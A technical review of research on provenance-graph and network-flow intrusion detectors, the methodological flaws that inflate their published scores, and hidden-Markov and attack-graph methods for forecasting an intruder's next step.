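In *Sometimes Simpler is Better*, Bilot, Jiang and colleagues (2025) reimplemented eight published detectors in one framework, then built Velox to test whether all this context is necessary. For each event, Velox takes the text attached to the two nodes (a process's command line, a file's path or a connection's network address). It converts each text into a vector with word2vec and feeds both vectors to a small neural network, which predicts the event's type. The anomaly score is the same negative logarithm as before. Velox flags the nodes attached to any event that scores above a threshold, which it sets automatically from validation data.

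In the nginx example, Velox would use only the names "nginx" and "index.html" to predict "read". It doesn't use the earlier request or what other processes did with the file. Each event therefore needs a small, fixed amount of computation, and Velox can score events as they arrive.

Velox discards everything outside the individual event. It represents two processes with the same command line identically, even if an intruder has injected code into one of them. Velox can still catch the injected process if that process touches an unfamiliar file or address and the type of event is unexpected, but it can't detect an abnormal sequence of twenty individually normal events.

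Velox matched the best detectors on five of seven DARPA datasets using names alone. Bilot and Pasquier had not expected this, and asked whether the attacks in the public data are too conspicuous. Intruders in the DARPA exercises ran programs whose names and locations stood out, whereas the SolarWinds intruder chose names that blended in. The second kind of intruder should be harder to catch with a model that depends on text.

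### Euler and Argus: graphs of machines

Network-flow detectors have to build their graph from connections between machines. *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Zhao and Hassan, 2026) breaks several of these detectors, including Euler and Argus, into comparable stages. Both divide the record into time windows and make one graph for each, with machines as nodes and their logins or traffic as edges. A graph neural network gives each machine a vector based on its contacts in that window. A GRU then carries information from window to window, so a file server's vector in the afternoon also reflects which machines connected to it that morning.

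Euler uses these vectors to predict which machines will connect, and treats improbable connections as suspicious. Suppose an accountant's laptop contacts the mail server every day, and Euler gives that connection a probability of 0.95. An intruder then steals the accountant's password and uses the laptop to log in to a server that holds source code, a connection Euler gives a probability of 0.02. The same negative logarithm gives the first connection a score of about 0.05 and the second about 3.9. Euler thus measures how unusual it is for two particular machines to connect, which event-type prediction does not.

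For each connection, Euler's input identifies only the two machines, not what passed between them, so an intruder who moves along a well-used route looks the same as its usual user. Argus adds port numbers and flow statistics. It also trains with a loss aimed at average precision, a measure of how highly the model ranks malicious connections. This suits a task where the analyst can check only the first few alarms.

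These extra features are less informative than the text in host logs. Zhao and Hassan note that the statistics of attack traffic look almost identical to those of harmless traffic. An intruder who logs in with a stolen administrator's password may use the usual port, stay connected for a usual length of time and transfer a usual amount of data. A host log of the same session could include the command line of every program the intruder ran and the path of every file they opened. The success of a text-based model like Velox is therefore weak evidence of how well a simple model would work on flows. But when Zhao and Hassan tested a simple flow model, which scores each connection without a graph encoder, it came first on two of four datasets.

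Dividing time into windows lets Euler and Argus process a large network as a series of manageable graphs, but it discards the order of connections within each window. If machine A contacts B and B contacts C, the graph may look the same whichever connection came first, although an intruder could travel from A to C only if A contacted B first. In Zhao and Hassan's tests, the choice of window length shifted average precision by a relative 38% on average. None of the 18 combinations of detector and dataset that they replayed could raise an alarm as events arrived, which matters when an intruder needs only seconds to reach the next machine.

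### SLEUTH and HOLMES: written rules over the graph

Rule-based provenance systems use the same kind of graph but replace the learned score with rules based on human knowledge of how attacks work. Their advantage is that the rule behind each alarm explains why it was raised.

SLEUTH, which Hossain, Milajerdi and colleagues (2018), in *SLEUTH*, designed, uses two kinds of tag. One records how far the source of a process, file or connection can be trusted, from "benign authentic" down to "unknown". The other records how confidential the data are, from "public" up to "secret". By default, anything new inherits the lowest trust and the highest confidentiality among its inputs. SLEUTH raises an alarm in four situations:

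- A trusted process runs code from a less trusted source.
- A less trusted process modifies a more trusted file.
- An untrusted process sends sensitive data over the network.
- An untrusted process makes data executable.

SLEUTH keeps separate trust tags for a program's code and its data. When nginx receives a request from an unknown address, SLEUTH marks nginx's data as untrusted but leaves the code's tag unchanged, so it doesn't treat serving a page as suspicious. If nginx saves a file from that address and a trusted process later runs it, SLEUTH raises an alarm, even if somebody has copied, unpacked or renamed the file in between.

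The tags also help trace an attack back to its source. SLEUTH searches for the path with the lowest total weight from the alarm to an untrusted entry point. Steps between two untrusted items have a weight of 1, steps from an untrusted item to a trusted one have a weight of 0, and steps between trusted items have a very high weight. The search therefore tends to follow the intruder's activity. In one case, SLEUTH reduced 38.5 million events to a graph of 130.

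SLEUTH is fast because a few tags summarise the whole history of a file or process, and because its graph needs only about ten bytes of memory per event. The tags do not show whether activity is usual for that machine, and they spread too widely unless somebody writes exceptions. For example, a Linux shell's command history file would carry an untrusted tag from one session to the next. Hossain and colleagues wrote exceptions for that file and for the remote login server, and recommend them for software updaters that check the supplier's signature. An exception for updaters would have marked the tainted Orion update as trusted, because SolarWinds had signed it.

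HOLMES links suspicious events into a connected account of an attack. Its rules match events to seven attack stages, and most of the rules have prerequisites. Running a command shell, for example, counts as a foothold only if it has a sufficiently close causal link to an earlier sign of compromise. HOLMES measures closeness by counting the separate processes an intruder would have had to compromise to control the whole path between the two events. In an attack on nginx, a process that only reads nginx's error log has a weaker link to the attack than a process that nginx started.

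HOLMES then rates the severity of each stage as 2 for low, 6 for medium, 8 for high and 10 for critical, or 1 if nothing happened. It raises each number to a power that grows from 1.1 for the first stage to 1.7 for the last, and multiplies the results. The following score is from a DARPA exercise in which the attackers took over an nginx server.

| Stage | What happened | Severity | Power | Result |
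|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial compromise | nginx made part of its memory executable | 6 | 1.1 | 7.2 |
| Foothold | nginx contacted the attackers' server | 2 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Privilege escalation | nginx gained full administrator rights | 8 | 1.3 | 14.9 |
| Internal reconnaissance | The attackers ran commands and read password data | 8 | 1.4 | 18.4 |
| Lateral movement | Nothing | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Completing the mission | nginx sent the data out | 8 | 1.6 | 27.9 |
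| Covering tracks | The attackers deleted a temporary file | 6 | 1.7 | 21.0 |

The product is about 2.65 million, while the highest score for harmless activity on the same machine was 133. An analyst can tell from this table what happened and in roughly which stages, which is not possible from a reconstruction error.

The multiplication makes HOLMES good at recognising an attack that has gone through many stages, but less suited to one that has just begun. Across the nine attacks in the first test, the lowest score was 608, for an attack that the intruders never finished. That score would have fallen below the threshold of 1,378 that Milajerdi and colleagues set for a later live test, in which intruders could also move between machines.

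HOLMES ignores events that match no rule, and so cut about three million events to 86 suspicious steps in one five-day recording. Milajerdi and colleagues argue that rules about the stages of an attack should keep working when exploits change, because an intruder who finds a new way in must still gain a foothold and collect data. Cheng and colleagues reply that such rules will always lag behind intruders who use new methods. Both can be right, because an intruder who gets in with a new exploit may match an old rule only at a later stage, too late for an early warning.

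Normal activity also creates work for whoever maintains the rules. HOLMES learns some harmless matches from clean data and records how many bytes each usually involves. This lets it ignore nginx reading the system's list of user accounts once at start-up but still raise an alarm if nginx reads much more of it later. In the live test, however, administrators who logged in remotely from untrusted addresses set off false alarms, because HOLMES added up the severity of everything they did. The remedy was another hand-written exception for the login server.

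## What the reported detection scores measure

Designers of provenance-based detectors have often reported near-perfect scores on the public test data. Bilot and colleagues rebuilt eight of these detectors and concluded that they were not practical to deploy. Many gave the analyst tens of thousands of nodes or events to check, and the published scores did not penalise this. The choice of what to count as malicious, which version of the model to report and where to set the threshold can also raise a score without improving the alarms.

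### Which nodes count as malicious

DARPA's documents describe each staged attack in words, so researchers have to decide which nodes of the provenance graph belong to it. ThreaTrace (a 2022 detector that predicts each node's type), Flash and Magic count every node within two steps of an attack node as malicious. Kairos counts every node in the same batch of events as an attack node. R-CAID, which links nodes to their root causes, counts everything that descends from the attack's starting point. Jiang and colleagues instead compared DARPA's descriptions with the data by hand and counted only the nodes directly involved. The table shows how many nodes each method labels malicious in six recordings from DARPA's 2018 and 2019 exercises.

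| Recording | All test nodes | Within two steps | Same batch | All descendants | Checked by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadets 2018 | 268,153 | 12,852 | 4,929 | 2,062 | 68 |
| Theia 2018 | 699,295 | 25,362 | 51,098 | 35,794 | 118 |
| ClearScope 2018 | 111,394 | 32,451 | 8,727 | 2,750 | 41 |
| Cadets 2019 | 3,111,378 | 20,524 | 717,783 | 401,065 | 123 |
| Theia 2019 | 747,452 | 162,724 | 61,368 | 9,374 | 69 |
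| ClearScope 2019 | 150,725 | 48,488 | 8,636 | 1,020 | 51 |

Labeling more nodes as malicious raises the base rate, which makes high precision much easier to reach. In ClearScope 2018, the two-step method labels 29% of all nodes as malicious, so a detector that raised alarms at random would have a precision of 29%, compared with 0.04% under the hand-checked labels.

The scoring program can inflate precision further. Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, ran ThreaTrace's released models on Cadets and got 994 alarms. Only seven were on nodes in ThreaTrace's own long list of malicious nodes, a precision of 0.7%. ThreaTrace's scoring program reports 93.8% for the same alarms because it counts a missed malicious node as detected if it lies within two steps of a detected one, and ignores false alarms within two steps of a malicious node. These rules raise the number of correct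 detections from seven to 12,847 and lower the number of false alarms from 987 to 843.

Agreeing on the labels would not fix this. When Moon and colleagues switched to the hand-checked labels, ThreaTrace's precision rose slightly to 0.9% under exact matching but fell to 3.7% under ThreaTrace's own scoring program. Magic's precision on Cadets fell from 94.4% to under 0.1% when only the labels changed. Most of that fall came about because a smaller share of nodes was labeled malicious, but Magic's alarms were also less concentrated on the hand-checked nodes than on those in the longer list.

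On Cadets, 79% of Velox's false alarms were within two steps of a malicious node, but so were 82% of comparable harmless nodes that had raised no alarm. Closeness to the attack was therefore no sign that an alarm was useful, which weakens one argument for generous scoring, that a nearby alarm can still lead an analyst to the attack. On Theia, the figures were 85% and 71%, so closeness may carry a little information there. The hand-checked labels come from the group that built Orthrus, and nobody has established that they are correct.

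### Attack detection precision

Since one reliable alarm can be enough to start an investigation, Bilot and colleagues introduced attack detection precision (ADP). To compute it, an evaluator ranks all nodes by anomaly score and works down the list. At each position, the evaluator records the precision so far and the share of attacks with at least one node reached so far. ADP is the area under the curve of the largest share of attacks found at each level of precision. It is 1 if the detector finds every attack with perfect precision, and close to 0 if it finds them only when nearly all the alarms are false.

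Suppose the data contain two attacks. The highest-scoring node belongs to the first attack, the next two are harmless, the fourth belongs to the second attack, and thousands of harmless nodes follow. The detector finds half the attacks at a precision of 1 and both at a precision of 0.5, which gives an ADP of about 0.88. If the second attack first appeared at position 1,000, ADP would still be about 0.5, though few analysts would check that many nodes. One copy of Orthrus trained by Moon and colleagues had an ADP of 0.501, but the last attack first appeared in its ranking at position 6,754.

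Bilot and Pasquier report that only Orthrus and Velox came close to a perfect ADP on Cadets 2018, and that Velox used far less time and memory. That comparison is the main evidence that a small neural network can match much heavier models, so it matters whether those scores are reliable.

### Choosing the model on the test data

Training saves a series of models, called checkpoints, and researchers choose which one to report. The released code for Orthrus and Velox uses the attack labels to pick the checkpoint that does best on the test data. A company could not do this, because it does not know which of next month's events will be malicious.

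To measure the effect, Moon and colleagues trained 40 copies of each detector on each of two recordings, with different random starting points for the text vectors. They compared the mean ADP of the checkpoints chosen using the test data with the mean for the last checkpoints. The final column gives the average number of nodes an analyst must check, starting from the highest score, before seeing at least one node from every attack.

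| Recording | Detector | ADP, chosen on test data | ADP, last checkpoint | Nodes to check, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadets 2018 | Orthrus | 0.526 | 0.280 | 1,228 |
| Cadets 2018 | Velox | 0.334 | 0.179 | 1,174 |
| Theia 2018 | Orthrus | 0.565 | 0.274 | 15,377 |
| Theia 2018 | Velox | 0.755 | 0.423 | 443 |

Choosing the checkpoint on the test data, rather than using the last one, raised the ADP by between 0.16 and 0.33 but did not change which detector came first. The gain might have arisen because these models get worse with too much training, which would make the last checkpoint a poor choice. To check this, Moon and colleagues gave each copy the checkpoint that worked best for the other 39 copies, and the results were close to those for the last checkpoint. Most of the gain therefore came from picking whichever checkpoint happened to suit a particular copy and the test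 data.

ThreaTrace's code also uses test results to decide which of its models to keep. Magic's code sets its alarm threshold using the test labels, although the Magic paper describes a threshold based on the false positive rate for harmless data. Magic also trains on events recorded after the test period. Direct use of attack labels is common, but the audit found none in the code of Flash or NodLink.

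### Thresholds set at the highest harmless score

Orthrus and Velox flag a node if its score exceeds the highest score in the harmless validation data. With this threshold, the false-alarm rate depends only on the amount of validation data, provided that no two scores are equal and that harmless validation and test scores are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely.

Take *N* harmless validation scores and add the score of one harmless test node. Each of the *N* + 1 scores has the same chance of being the highest. The test node raises a false alarm only if its own score is the highest, so

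chance of a false alarm = 1 / (*N* + 1)

With *N* validation nodes and *M* harmless test nodes, the expected number of false alarms is *M* / (*N* + 1). For 100,000 validation nodes and 300,000 harmless test nodes, that is about three false alarms.

This formula does not depend on the quality of the detector. A program that scored every node at random would also raise about three false alarms, so a low false positive rate under this rule is weak evidence that a model has learned anything. The rule also does not let operators directly choose the rate they want. When Moon and colleagues shrank only the validation set, keeping one Cadets model and its test scores fixed, the median number of false alarms rose from two to 464.

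Exchangeability fails when normal activity changes. On ClearScope, network connections that were absent from the training data caused most of one model's false alarms. A longer test period also violates exchangeability, because a node's score is its highest over all time windows, and more windows give it more chances to score high.

Other threshold rules have worse problems. The network-flow detectors Argus and Euler set their threshold at a percentile of the scores in a random sample, so it changes from run to run. When Zhao and Hassan ran each detector ten times per dataset, up to 24 attack campaigns in the LANL data switched between detected and missed for Argus. Pikachu, another network-flow detector, sets its threshold using the labelled test scores. When Zhao and Hassan instead set the threshold using the first half of the test period and applied it to the second, the share of LANL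 campaigns detected fell from 59.6% to zero.

### Tuning and random variation

Designers usually tune their own detector extensively but leave its rivals at their default settings, according to Bilot and Pasquier. Jiang and colleagues did tune the rivals when they tested Orthrus, using the same kind of search over settings for all of them. Default settings can seriously lower a detector's scores, because detectors tend to be sensitive to their settings, but none of these studies reports how much of the published improvements comes from unequal tuning.

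*PIDSMaker*, the common framework for most of these comparisons, notes that most studies report a single run, even though the same detector can give very different results with a different random seed. Five copies of NodLink trained by Moon and colleagues had ADPs from 0.00 to 0.67 on Cadets, with a mean of 0.32. A designer who published only the best copy would report about twice the mean. Even with 40 copies, the 95% intervals for mean ADP on Cadets overlapped, at 0.22 to 0.35 for Orthrus and 0.10 to 0.27 for Velox, so it is not certain that Orthrus is better there.

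### A bug in Velox

Velox is meant to use only the names of an event's two nodes, but Moon and colleagues found that its released code mistakenly also gives the model some information about the rest of the graph.

The bug is in the step that collects node vectors for a batch of events. Suppose a node has the vector *x*, and the batch contains events that start at this node as well as *d* events that end at it. The code averages the copies from the events that start there, which gives *x*, then adds *d* more copies and divides by *d*:

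(*x* + *dx*) / *d* = (1 + 1/*d*)*x*

The node's numbers double if one event ended there, but grow by half if two did. The model could therefore learn how many events ended at each node, which depends on the graph and not on the node's name.

Moon and colleagues isolated the bug's effect by giving the model only each node's type, such as process or file. They trained five pairs of models on each of two recordings, Cadets and Theia. The models in a pair had the same inputs and starting points, but only one had the bug. Fixing the bug cut mean ADP from 0.22 to 0.001 on Cadets and from 0.65 to 0.0005 on Theia. Node types alone were nearly useless, so almost all of the buggy models' scores came from the bug.

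Velox normally uses names, which carry useful information. With names encoded by word2vec, fixing the bug lowered the ADP on Cadets by about 0.38 but had no clear effect on Theia. With a different file-path encoding, the corrected Velox reached an ADP of 1.00 on Cadets. A small model without a graph neural network can therefore still compete with heavier ones, as Bilot and colleagues found. But the original results do not show that names alone were enough, because the released model also received information about the graph.

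The corrected Velox does not generally outperform Orthrus. With word2vec and the last checkpoint, Orthrus had the higher mean ADP on Cadets 2018, while Velox scored higher on both Theia recordings and on ClearScope 2019. On the 2019 Theia data, Velox averaged 0.275 and Orthrus 0.003, but Velox's results varied greatly between runs.

### A list of known program names

Conspicuous names in the public data might explain many of the good scores. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a simple allowlist of every program name and path in the training data. Any process that isn't on the list raises an alarm.

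The researchers compared the allowlist with Orthrus, Velox, Magic and their own new model, Theseus, on four of the 2018 recordings. Theseus combines a graph neural network with a transformer, which compares the nodes within each 15-minute window. Each learned model's threshold was the highest score it gave to harmless validation data. The researchers chose checkpoints using earlier attacks outside the test period, which a company with records of past attacks could also do.

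The table gives each method's F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The score is close to zero if either precision or recall is. "Text quality" is the share of name, path and address fields that are filled in, multiplied by the variety, in bits, of the words in them.

| Recording | Text quality | Allowlist F1 | Best learned F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadets | 24.0% × 7.25 = 1.74 | 0.021 | 0.007 (Velox) |
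| FiveDirections | 42.4% × 9.35 = 3.97 | 0.006 | 0.000 (all) |
| Trace | 53.0% × 5.56 = 2.95 | 0.107 | 0.008 (Theseus) |
| Theia | 87.0% × 7.72 = 6.72 | 0.273 | 0.251 (Theseus) |

The allowlist had the best F1 on all four recordings, but it was not a good detector. On Cadets it caught only about 1% of the attack processes, and on FiveDirections over 99% of its alarms were false. It would also miss an intruder who uses only programs already on the machine. Outscoring other learned models on this data is therefore not enough to show that a model has learned useful behaviour.

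The exception was Theia, where Theseus ranked malicious processes far better than the other learned models, with an average precision of 0.55 against 0.09 for Magic, the next best. The strict threshold reduced its F1. Lowering the threshold to 60% of its original value raised F1 to 0.62, well above the allowlist's, with a false positive rate of only 0.03%. But nobody would know to choose 60% without seeing the test results.

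Guerra and colleagues suggest that richer models can show an advantage on Theia because its text fields are more complete and varied. This is plausible, but four recordings are too few to confirm it, and Theia also differs in its attacks and normal activity. Theseus may also have benefited from its settings. It used extra features describing each node's connections on the other three recordings but not on Theia, and each time the setting used was the one with the better average precision in the test. With those features, its average precision on Theia was 0.31, still well above Magic's.

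The study also shows that a detector can have a good ADP without producing a useful reconstruction of the attack. On Cadets, Velox had an ADP of 0.87, and 88% of its alarms were correct on average, but it caught under 1% of the attack processes. An analyst would learn that an attack was happening but would have to find nearly all of it by other means.

That ADP of 0.87 is also almost five times the 0.18 that Moon and colleagues report for Velox on the same recording. Guerra and colleagues scored only processes and used different labels, while Moon and colleagues scored files and connections as well, fixed the bug and used the last checkpoint. It is impossible to say which of these differences caused the gap, but an ADP means little without a description of how it was measured.

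### Faults in the recordings

Some of the recordings lack information a more capable model would need. Cadets contains only 130 different command strings for nearly 225,000 processes, and FiveDirections records a command line for only 3.1% of processes. About 7% of the FiveDirections records are out of order, and the log has gaps of up to 8.5 days. Most detectors build their graphs from only processes, files and network connections, so before training they drop the nearly 60% of events in Theia and Trace that do not link two of these.

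Cai and colleagues add that the normal activity in OpTC changes between the training and test periods, and that the documentation does not explain why. A detector may raise false alarms because of this change, or score well because the attack coincides with it. Neither result would be much evidence of how the detector would perform in a company's network.

### Network-flow detectors

Network-flow detectors have similar problems, and data preparation can matter even more for them because the graph has to be built from traffic records. Zhao and Hassan tested five detectors on four datasets: LANL, OpTC, Campus (traffic recorded at a network gateway, with scripted attacks added) and CI-2017 (laboratory traffic). They compared each detector's own data preparation with a common procedure. The common procedure raised VGRNN's average precision on LANL from 0.002 to 0.620 and lowered Anomal-E's on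 CI-2017 from 0.875 to 0.605. Differences between published scores may therefore mostly reflect who prepared the data and how.

Changing a single setting can greatly change a detector's score. On OpTC, Argus had an average precision of 0.760 with six-minute windows but 0.033 with 150-minute windows. Its average precision also fell to 0.033 when the windows stayed at six minutes but Argus was given the traffic statistics it was designed to use. On LANL, adding those statistics raised its average precision but reduced the number of campaigns it detected.

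The simple flow model came first on two of the four datasets. It learns a compact summary of normal connections and gives a high score to connections that the summary reproduces badly. It ran in under two minutes, while Pikachu took 17 hours. Its win on OpTC means little, because 97.6% of the events in the test period were malicious, so flagging everything would give a precision of 97.6%. The model nearly did this, flagging 59% of the harmless events as well as the attacks.

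The simple model also did much worse on Campus, where its average precision was 0.32 and Pikachu's was 0.92. On LANL, VGRNN scored 0.62 and the simple model 0.51. So the more complex models sometimes help, though Zhao and Hassan found no design that was best on every dataset.

The simple model is still not ready for use. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it caught 34% of the malicious events on LANL and under 4% on the other three datasets. Some detectors with reasonable rankings did even worse once a threshold turned their scores into alarms. VGRNN had an average precision of 0.45 on Campus, but its threshold was so high that it detected no campaigns.

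### New test data and new measures

Cai and colleagues made two datasets of more recent attack techniques and ran eight detectors on them with the default settings in *PIDSMaker*. On the first dataset, Kairos, Orthrus, R-CAID and Velox caught none of the 20 malicious nodes. Magic caught all 20 but raised 24,843 false alarms. On the second, Orthrus caught four of the 44 malicious nodes with seven false alarms, a precision of 36%. Magic caught 42 with 2,074 false alarms, and Velox again caught none.

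These results agree with the poor performance on company data, but each dataset contains only one short attack, and tuning could have helped some detectors. ThreaTrace caught every malicious node on both datasets but raised 88,235 false alarms on the first. This result may also be due to a programming error. Moon and colleagues found that the version of ThreaTrace in *PIDSMaker* flags nodes whose type it predicts confidently and correctly, whereas the original treats such nodes as harmless. In their tests, the *PIDSMaker* version flagged every node.

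Cai and colleagues also propose two new measures. The first uses their weights that favour early detections:

time-weighted recall = weight of malicious items caught / weight of all malicious items

Suppose an attack has four events with weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. A detector that catches only the first two has a time-weighted recall of 1.75 / 2.5, or 70%. One that catches only the last two has 30%, although ordinary recall is 50% in both cases. Time-weighted precision applies these weights to both correct and false alarms. This is harder to justify, because a late false alarm counts for less but takes just as long to check.

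The second measure, coverage, is the share of attack techniques for which a detector reaches a required recall. If the required recall is 80% and the detector reaches it for six of ten techniques, its coverage is 60%. Coverage would reveal a detector whose overall recall is high because it catches one common technique, even though it misses the other nine. Evaluators can also require a minimum precision for each technique, but they would then need a rule for assigning false alarms to techniques, since a false alarm belongs to none.

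Cai and colleagues report only ordinary precision and recall for the eight detectors, and say they still have to design and run the experiments for the two new measures. Both measures need labels that give the time and technique of each malicious item, and many existing datasets lack such labels.

### What a credible evaluation must disclose

Moon and colleagues set out six reporting requirements. Together with the other studies, they suggest that an evaluation should:

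- State exactly which items count as malicious, and count an alarm as correct only if it falls on one of them. Any credit for nearby nodes belongs in a separate figure.
- Report how many attacks appear among a fixed number of top-ranked items, such as the first 100, and how it orders items with equal scores. For one version of Velox on Theia, different orders changed the average number of nodes an analyst would have to check from 24 to over 46,000.
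- Give the number of training runs and the spread of their results, and tune rival detectors as thoroughly as the new one.
- Say which data determined the checkpoint, settings and threshold, and use no attack labels from the test period for any of them.
- Keep training, validation and test data in time order, and report how long each attack went on before the first alarm.
- Publish the individual scores and the code that prepares the data, including the length of the time windows.
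- Include a trivial rival, such as an allowlist.

An evaluation should also test the alert limit that analysts will work with. On Theia 2019, Moon and colleagues replayed the scores in time order with a limit of ten alerts, and the system discarded both correct alerts because earlier ones had filled the queue. On Cadets 2019, the system caught both attacks with a limit of ten but missed both with a limit of five. Ranking the whole recording at once would not reveal this problem, because a high score from the last day can displace a lower one from the first.

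These requirements are hard to meet in full, even for Moon and colleagues, who wrote them. They acknowledge that they took settings from *PIDSMaker* without knowing how its designers had chosen them, that their Cadets data are not in time order, and that some of the records needed to check their thresholds are still private.

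## Predicting the attacker's next step

Forecasting covers two tasks. One is to estimate whether somebody will attack an organisation, using outside facts such as its industry and which groups have attacked similar targets. The other is to estimate what an intruder already in the network will do next, using the network's alarms.

Forecasts of the first kind assume that attackers will keep choosing similar victims. KIberblick's *ARTEX* (2026), a German account of a campaign that began in October 2026, shows how this assumption can fail. The Chinese group Vapor Panda had mostly targeted governments, think tanks and the energy sector. In this campaign it targeted foreign ministries again, but also American semiconductor, pharmaceutical and financial companies. A forecast based on past targets would have warned the ministries but given a chip maker little reason to worry. Even with a correct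 warning, a ministry would not have known which server to protect first, which is what the second kind of forecast is for.

### Hidden Markov models

Defenders have to infer an intruder's current stage from alarms, but some alarms are false and some stages may produce none. A hidden Markov model uses two sets of probabilities to describe this. Transition probabilities give the chance that the intruder moves from one stage to another between one period and the next. Emission probabilities give the chance of each observable sign during each stage. In this model, the next stage depends only on the current one, not on how the intruder got there or how long they have stayed.

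The defender assigns a probability to each stage of the attack and updates these probabilities every period. Suppose the defender assigns 0.8 to the intruder having only a foothold and 0.2 to the intruder moving laterally. In each period, an intruder with only a foothold starts moving laterally with probability 0.1, and an intruder who has started continues. The chance of an alarm is 0.05 while the intruder has only a foothold and 0.5 during lateral movement.

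The update first accounts for the chance that the intruder has just changed stages, which raises the belief in lateral movement to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. It then multiplies the belief in each stage by the probability of the defender's observation given that stage, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

| | Foothold | Lateral movement |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| After a possible move | 0.72 | 0.28 |
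| Times the chance of an alarm | 0.72 × 0.05 = 0.036 | 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.140 |
| **Belief after an alarm** | **0.20** | **0.80** |
| Times the chance of silence | 0.72 × 0.95 = 0.684 | 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.140 |
| **Belief after silence** | **0.83** | **0.17** |

With *a*ᵢⱼ for the probability of moving from stage *i* to stage *j*, the general rule is:

new belief in *j* ∝ *P*(observation | *j*) × Σᵢ (old belief in *i* × *a*ᵢⱼ)

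An alarm changes the defender's belief a lot because it is ten times as likely during lateral movement as during a foothold. Silence changes it much less because half of the periods of lateral movement produce no alarm. To forecast the next period, the defender applies the transition step again without new evidence. The forecast probability of lateral movement is 0.82 after an alarm and 0.25 after silence.

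The probabilities are usually learned with the Baum–Welch algorithm. It starts with guesses, works out which hidden stages they imply for a set of recorded alarms, adjusts the probabilities to make those alarms more likely, and repeats. The Viterbi algorithm finds the single most likely sequence of stages behind the alarms, which is useful for reconstructing an attack as well as predicting its next step.

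### When silence misleads

Suppose the intruder finds a way to move laterally that raises an alarm with probability 0.05 instead of 0.5. Silence is now equally likely in both stages, so it doesn't indicate which stage the intruder is in, and the correct probability of lateral movement after a silent period is 0.28. A defender who still uses the old alarm rate calculates 0.17 and underestimates the threat.

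The gap widens as the silence continues. After ten silent periods, the defender's belief in lateral movement has fallen to 0.12, while the correct belief has risen to 0.72. The defender calculates correctly at every step but uses one outdated probability, and has no reason to suspect this from the silence alone.

Silence can also mean that a log has stopped arriving. A defender who knows the record is missing should skip the evidence step, which again gives 0.28. Checking that each machine is still sending logs therefore improves the forecast, even if the check provides no information about the intruder.

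### E-HiDNet and its synthetic campaigns

A simple hidden Markov model treats each alert as one of a few types and ignores details such as its severity. *Deep Recurrent Hidden Markov Learning Framework for Multi-Stage Advanced Persistent Threat Prediction* (Tijjani, Ghita and colleagues, January 2026) presents E-HiDNet, which adds a neural network to use more of this information. Three convolutional layers extract patterns from the alerts, and two recurrent layers carry information forward from earlier alerts. The output goes to a hidden Markov model with five stages: entry, contact with the intruder's server, privilege escalation, discovery of data, and exfiltration.

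When an alert is missing, E-HiDNet skips the evidence step and allows for several transitions at once. In the earlier example, the chance that a foothold has become lateral movement within two periods is 1 − 0.9², or 0.19. This helps only if the system can identify where an alert is missing.

Tijjani and colleagues report that E-HiDNet predicts attack stages with 98.8% to 100% accuracy on synthetic data, which they used because recordings of real campaigns with labelled stages are scarce. *S-DAPT-2026* (Tijjani, Ghita and colleagues, 2026) describes the dataset, which imitates campaigns on university and company networks and includes 14 types of alert. The paper criticises an earlier synthetic dataset for its scripted attack paths, but the new one was also generated under the guidance of a model of the attack stages. E-HiDNet may therefore have learned the generator's rules more than the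 habits of real intruders.

The current stage is also easy to recognise in these data because each alert type belongs to only one stage. A connection to the anonymity network Tor always means exfiltration, for instance, and a scan always means discovery, although real intruders scan at several stages. Each alert's 31 fields include an inferred stage and a campaign identifier. If the model received those two fields as inputs, it was given part of the answer.

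Some of the reported figures are inconsistent. Of the 126,948 alerts, 40% are described as part of an attack in one passage and 80,000 (63%) in another. The test set should contain about 19,000 alerts, but the results table shows over 57,000 correct predictions for one stage alone, so the table must either include alerts from outside the test set or count some more than once.

The comparison with the ordinary hidden Markov model that Ghafir and colleagues published in 2019 is more informative. The table gives each model's accuracy in predicting the next stage.

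| Alerts seen so far | Ordinary hidden Markov model | E-HiDNet |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43.6% | about 70% |
| 3 | 72.8% | about 88% |
| 4 | 93.3% | 98–100% |
| 5 or more | 100% | 98–100% |

E-HiDNet's lead over the ordinary model is largest with two alerts, although the abstract stresses its advantage with four or more. A forecast would also be most useful at two alerts, because a full campaign in this data has five steps. After four alerts from different steps, often only the theft of the data is left to predict. The 70% figure is therefore a better guide to the system's value as an early warning than the 98% figure. The ordinary model's results come from the 2019 paper, so differences in the test data may explain part of the lead.

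Cutting the training data from 3,700 attack alerts to 361 lowered E-HiDNet's next-stage accuracy by only about 2 to 9 percentage points. Tijjani and colleagues consider this a sign of robustness, but simple patterns in the generated campaigns could also explain it.

### Attack graphs and ADAPTD

An attack graph maps the moves an intruder could make through the network, which the stages in E-HiDNet do not show. Its nodes are positions an intruder could hold, such as control of the mail server, and its edges are the weaknesses or credentials that lead from one position to another. Programs can build the graph from a list of known weaknesses, so it lacks edges for undiscovered software flaws and unknown shared passwords. The graph shows which moves are possible but not which are likely, so a forecast also needs a probability for each edge.

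*ADAPTD* (Kim, Zhu and Dán, 2026), presented in August, combines an attack graph with hidden Markov models. It divides a network into subnetworks separated by firewalls and gives each one a short chain of stages: access, reconnaissance and lateral movement. Lateral movement in one subnetwork leads to access in the next. The same chain can describe each new entry because the techniques for lateral movement and initial access overlap. In MITRE's catalogue, 58% of the documented examples of lateral movement also appear as examples of initial access.

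Sending every alarm to one central computer would give the most complete picture but use a lot of bandwidth. In ADAPTD, each subnetwork updates its belief from its own alarms and tells its downstream neighbours only how strongly it believes that the intruder is moving laterally. It repeats this for each place where the attack might have started. A neighbour then calculates its own risk of being entered:

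chance of entry = Σ (weight of route × upstream belief in lateral movement × chance that a move succeeds)

Suppose a node has one upstream neighbour, which is compromised with an estimated probability of 0.8. If an attack from a compromised neighbour has a 5% chance of success per period, the attacker has a 4% chance of entering the node in that period. The node's estimated probability of compromise therefore rises before any alarm occurs there.

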